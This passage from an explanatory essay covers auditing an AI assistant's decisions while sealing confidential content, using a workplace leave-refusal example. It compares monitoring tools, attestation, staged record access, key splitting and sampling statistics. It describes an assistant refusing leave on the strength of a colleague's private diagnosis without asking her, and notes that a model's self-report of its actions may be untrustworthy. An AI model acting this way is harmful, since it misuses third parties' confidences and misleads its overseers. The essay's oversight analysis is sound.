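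AudAgent mainly serves the person using the agent. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to look up a friend called Bob by his email address and save his complete profile. The tool can show the user where Bob's address goes, but Bob would have to rely on the user to object.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip signs a statement containing the program's fingerprint, a process called attestation. Before anyone sends the key to the data, they can check this fingerprint to confirm that the chip is running the program they approved.

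For Tom's request, the firm and the auditor might approve a program containing a language model. The model would read the whole transcript inside the sealed area and answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear" to the question "Does the record support the reason for refusal?" Its judgement could be better than SealCall's, because it would read the actual text rather than compare a few hundred numbers.

The limited choice of answers is essential. If the model could explain itself freely, it might write that the colleague had cancer, and the diagnosis would then be outside the sealed area. Letting people ask any question would also be risky, because someone who could ask "Is the colleague ill?" and then "Is it cancer?" would soon learn the diagnosis from yes-or-no answers alone.

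Attestation proves which program ran, but not that its answer was right. It also cannot show that the firm supplied the true transcript, so the program would have to check the text against fingerprints the auditor already held. Everyone also has to trust the chip's maker. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from this kind of hardware, especially when an attacker has physical access to the machine. In Tom's case, the firm might have that access because it might own the machine.

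### Summaries of many conversations

An auditor sometimes needs no individual records. Gordoni reports in *Are You Using This ChatGPT Hack?* that OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT covered more than 1.5 million messages from 130,000 users, and that software analysed them so no researcher had to read them. According to the United Nations University, 4.2 per cent of the messages were about computer programming and 1.9 per cent were about relationships and personal reflection. Such figures depend on what the software counts. These count messages, so someone who confides in ChatGPT once and then asks for fifty recipes barely affects them.

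Tom's firm could use the same method to look for discrimination. Suppose the assistant refused 20 of 40 men who wanted leave to care for a parent but only 8 of 40 women. Each refusal might look reasonable on its own, and only the totals would suggest a problem. Tom could not tell from the totals whether his own refusal was unfair, since some of the 20 men may have worked at sites with a real shortage.

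Totals can also expose people when the groups are small. If the firm reported that "one refusal this year relied on a colleague's cancer treatment", everyone at Priya's site could work out who it was about. The firm should publish only figures that cover some minimum number of people, and leave out categories as specific as an illness.

The organisation that holds the conversations usually chooses which totals to publish. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes researcher Anka Reuel on AI companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real conversations to provide such a source. An auditor of Tom's firm would likewise want to choose the categories and run the count, rather than accept a finished table.

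The methods answer different questions:

| Method | What it can answer | What it could show about Tom's refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SealCall | Does this action resemble known unsafe ones? | Probably nothing, because the refusal looks normal |
| AudAgent | Did the agent handle data as its policy allows? | That it misused health data, if the policy is specific enough |
| Secure hardware | Any question that an approved program can judge | Whether the record supports the reason, as far as a model can tell |
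| Summaries | How often does something happen, and to whom? | Whether the assistant refuses men like Tom unusually often |

SealCall and AudAgent are built to detect forbidden actions. Whether Tom's refusal was justified depends on the staffing rule, what the assistant knew and whether it should have asked, so somebody will sometimes have to read part of the record.

### Opening the record in stages

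The firm can limit that reading by showing more of the record only when less has failed to answer the question. In Tom's case, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Who reads | What they see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Event data | Software, for every decision | Refused, minimum cover. Restricted memory entry used: yes. Colleague asked: no. Human review: none |
| 2. Reason with a sealed reference | An auditor, for selected decisions | "The other engineer may be unable to cover (sealed item 7). Refuse." |
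| 3. Sealed text | One named reader, after two people approve | "Cancer treatment until May. Wants nobody told" |
| 4. Disclosure | A regulator or court | Whatever it needs or orders |

**Event data.** A simple rule can flag every refusal, including Tom's, in which the assistant relied on a restricted entry about a colleague without asking that colleague. The flag gives the firm enough information to send the request back to a manager, who can ask Priya whether she can run the site. Nobody has to read what she typed. The rule works only if the software fills in the fields correctly, preferably by checking whether the assistant messaged Priya rather than relying on the model's own report.

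The manager who wants to know why the assistant behaved this way, or an auditor looking for faults in many decisions, can read the trace with the confidence replaced by a sealed reference, such as "sealed item 7". They can still see that the assistant treated "may be unable" as "unable", which is a fault in its reasoning whatever the item contains. The seal should look the same for every kind of secret so that it does not hint at illness.

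Some questions can only be answered from the sealed original text, such as whether the assistant misread the dates of Priya's treatment. The auditor should first write down a question that the passage can answer, such as "Does item 7 say that the colleague cannot run the site between 1 February and 30 April?" Two approvers then decide whether the question justifies opening the passage.

The firm can enforce this by splitting the encryption key. To split a key k, the software generates a random string a of the same length and calculates a second string b, so that

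k = a ⊕ b

where ⊕ compares the strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If a is 0110 and b is 1101, then k is 1011. One approver holds a and the other holds b. Either string alone is random and reveals nothing about the key. Other methods of splitting let any two of three people open the passage, so that one approver's holiday does not hold up a complaint.

Suppose both approve. The reader opens item 7 and learns that Priya is in treatment until May and wants nobody told, but finds nothing about whether she could run the site. The reader records the answer as "No, though it gives a reason to ask", and the auditor receives that sentence instead of the diagnosis. Even with the full text, the reader can't tell whether the firm could have given Tom his leave, because only Priya knows whether she could have covered for him and nobody asked her. In this case, the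 firm would have done better to stop at the first stage.

Whenever someone opens an entry, the software should log which one, when, who asked, who approved, the question, and the answer. The firm should also tell Priya that someone opened her entry to check a staffing decision, without mentioning Tom's father. With a log, anyone who opens entries out of curiosity risks being caught. If one manager made 40 of the year's 50 requests, the auditor would want to know why.

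**Disclosure.** If Tom and the firm still disagree about what he may see, the dispute can go to a regulator or court. By then, the earlier stages will have produced a short file with the event data, the sealed reason, the question and its answer. The firm can offer this file first and add item 7 only if the regulator or judge needs it.

A court does not have to follow the firm's stages, and can order the full transcript unless it has been deleted. Sealing only controls who reads Priya's words within the firm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who thought that if chatbot companies really cared about privacy, "they wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with". The same criticism applies to a firm that seals its transcripts but never deletes them.

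### How many records an auditor must read

Tom complained, so the firm knew which record to examine. An auditor looking for unfair refusals that nobody has complained about can read a random sample. If a share p of all refusals is unfair, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have at least a 95 per cent chance of including one, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The table gives the result for three values of p. The last column uses an invented figure of 30 per cent for the share of full transcripts that contain something another person told the assistant in confidence.

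| Share of refusals that are unfair | Records to read | Transcripts with a confidence among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | About 18 |
| 1% | 299 | About 90 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 900 |

The rarer a fault is, the more an auditor has to read to find it. An auditor working from full transcripts might read 900 confidences to find one unfair refusal. With sealed references, the same auditor could read 2,995 reasons and open only the few passages that seemed to matter.

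The formula assumes that the auditor recognises an unfair refusal on reading it, and sealing makes this harder. If the auditor can recognise only half of the unfair refusals from sealed records, then at a true rate of 5 per cent the auditor finds them at a rate of 2.5 per cent and must read 119 records instead of 59. Confiders are still better off, because 119 sealed records expose far less than 59 full ones.

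The formula also assumes a large pool of decisions. If a small office made 200 refusals in a year and one was unfair, the auditor would have to read 190 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. An office that size should run the event-data check on every decision instead of sampling.

Event data can also reduce how much an auditor has to read in a large organisation. Suppose 10 of 10,000 refusals are unfair. A random sample of 2,995 would contain about three of them. Now suppose a rule such as "colleague's entry used, colleague not asked" flagged 200 refusals, including eight of the unfair ones. An auditor who read all 200 could find those eight with about a fifteenth of the reading. The other two would be unflagged, so the auditor should still read a random sample of the unflagged refusals.

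### What a sample misses

If an auditor reads a random sample of 59 out of 10,000 refusals and finds nothing wrong, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent are unfair, but that could still be almost 500 refusals. If Tom's were one of them, the chance that the sample included it would be only about 1 in 170. Sampling checks how the assistant behaves in general but is likely to miss any particular unfair refusal, so people like Tom also need a way to complain.

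Unfair decisions may also cluster in a small group. If men who want leave to care for a parent account for 2 per cent of refusals, a random sample of 59 refusals will contain about one of them. An auditor who suspects prejudice against these men should take a separate sample of their requests and compare the decisions with those for women who asked for the same leave.

Sampling refusals will miss some unfairness. If the assistant tells Tom that leave in February is unlikely and he never applies, the list of refusals will not include him. The firm could also leave records off the list or edit them once it knows which ones the auditor wants, so the auditor should get a fingerprint of the complete log before choosing the random numbers.

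### Approvers who work for the firm

The two-person rule offers little protection if both people report to the manager whose assistant made the mistake, because that manager could decide both approvals. They could refuse to open a passage that would embarrass the firm and claim to be protecting Priya's privacy. They could also open a passage too readily because HR would like to know who is ill.

The firm might choose its data protection officer as one approver. Under the GDPR, these officers must not take instructions about how they do that job, and the firm may not dismiss them for doing it. These rules protect them, although the firm still pays many of them. The second approver could be someone the staff elect or an outside body appoints. A small firm might share an outside approver with other firms, since it would probably need one only a few times a year.

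Outsiders can approve access to a conversation without reading it themselves, so involving them doesn't have to expose it to more people. The approvers see the auditor's question, the event data and the sealed reason, and can usually judge from those whether the question needs an answer. If they agree, the software combines their halves of the key for the reader alone. An independent approver can then prevent misuse without learning that Priya has cancer.

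Refusals need a check too. The approvers should have to give a reason within a few days, which the software logs, and the auditor should be able to appeal a refusal to someone outside the firm. Otherwise the firm could block an audit by never approving a request. Someone should also represent Priya when the approvers decide, because the auditor wants the passage open and the firm may want it open or shut for its own reasons. The staff-elected approver is the natural choice, and could ask her, without naming Tom, whether she would rather answer the question herself.
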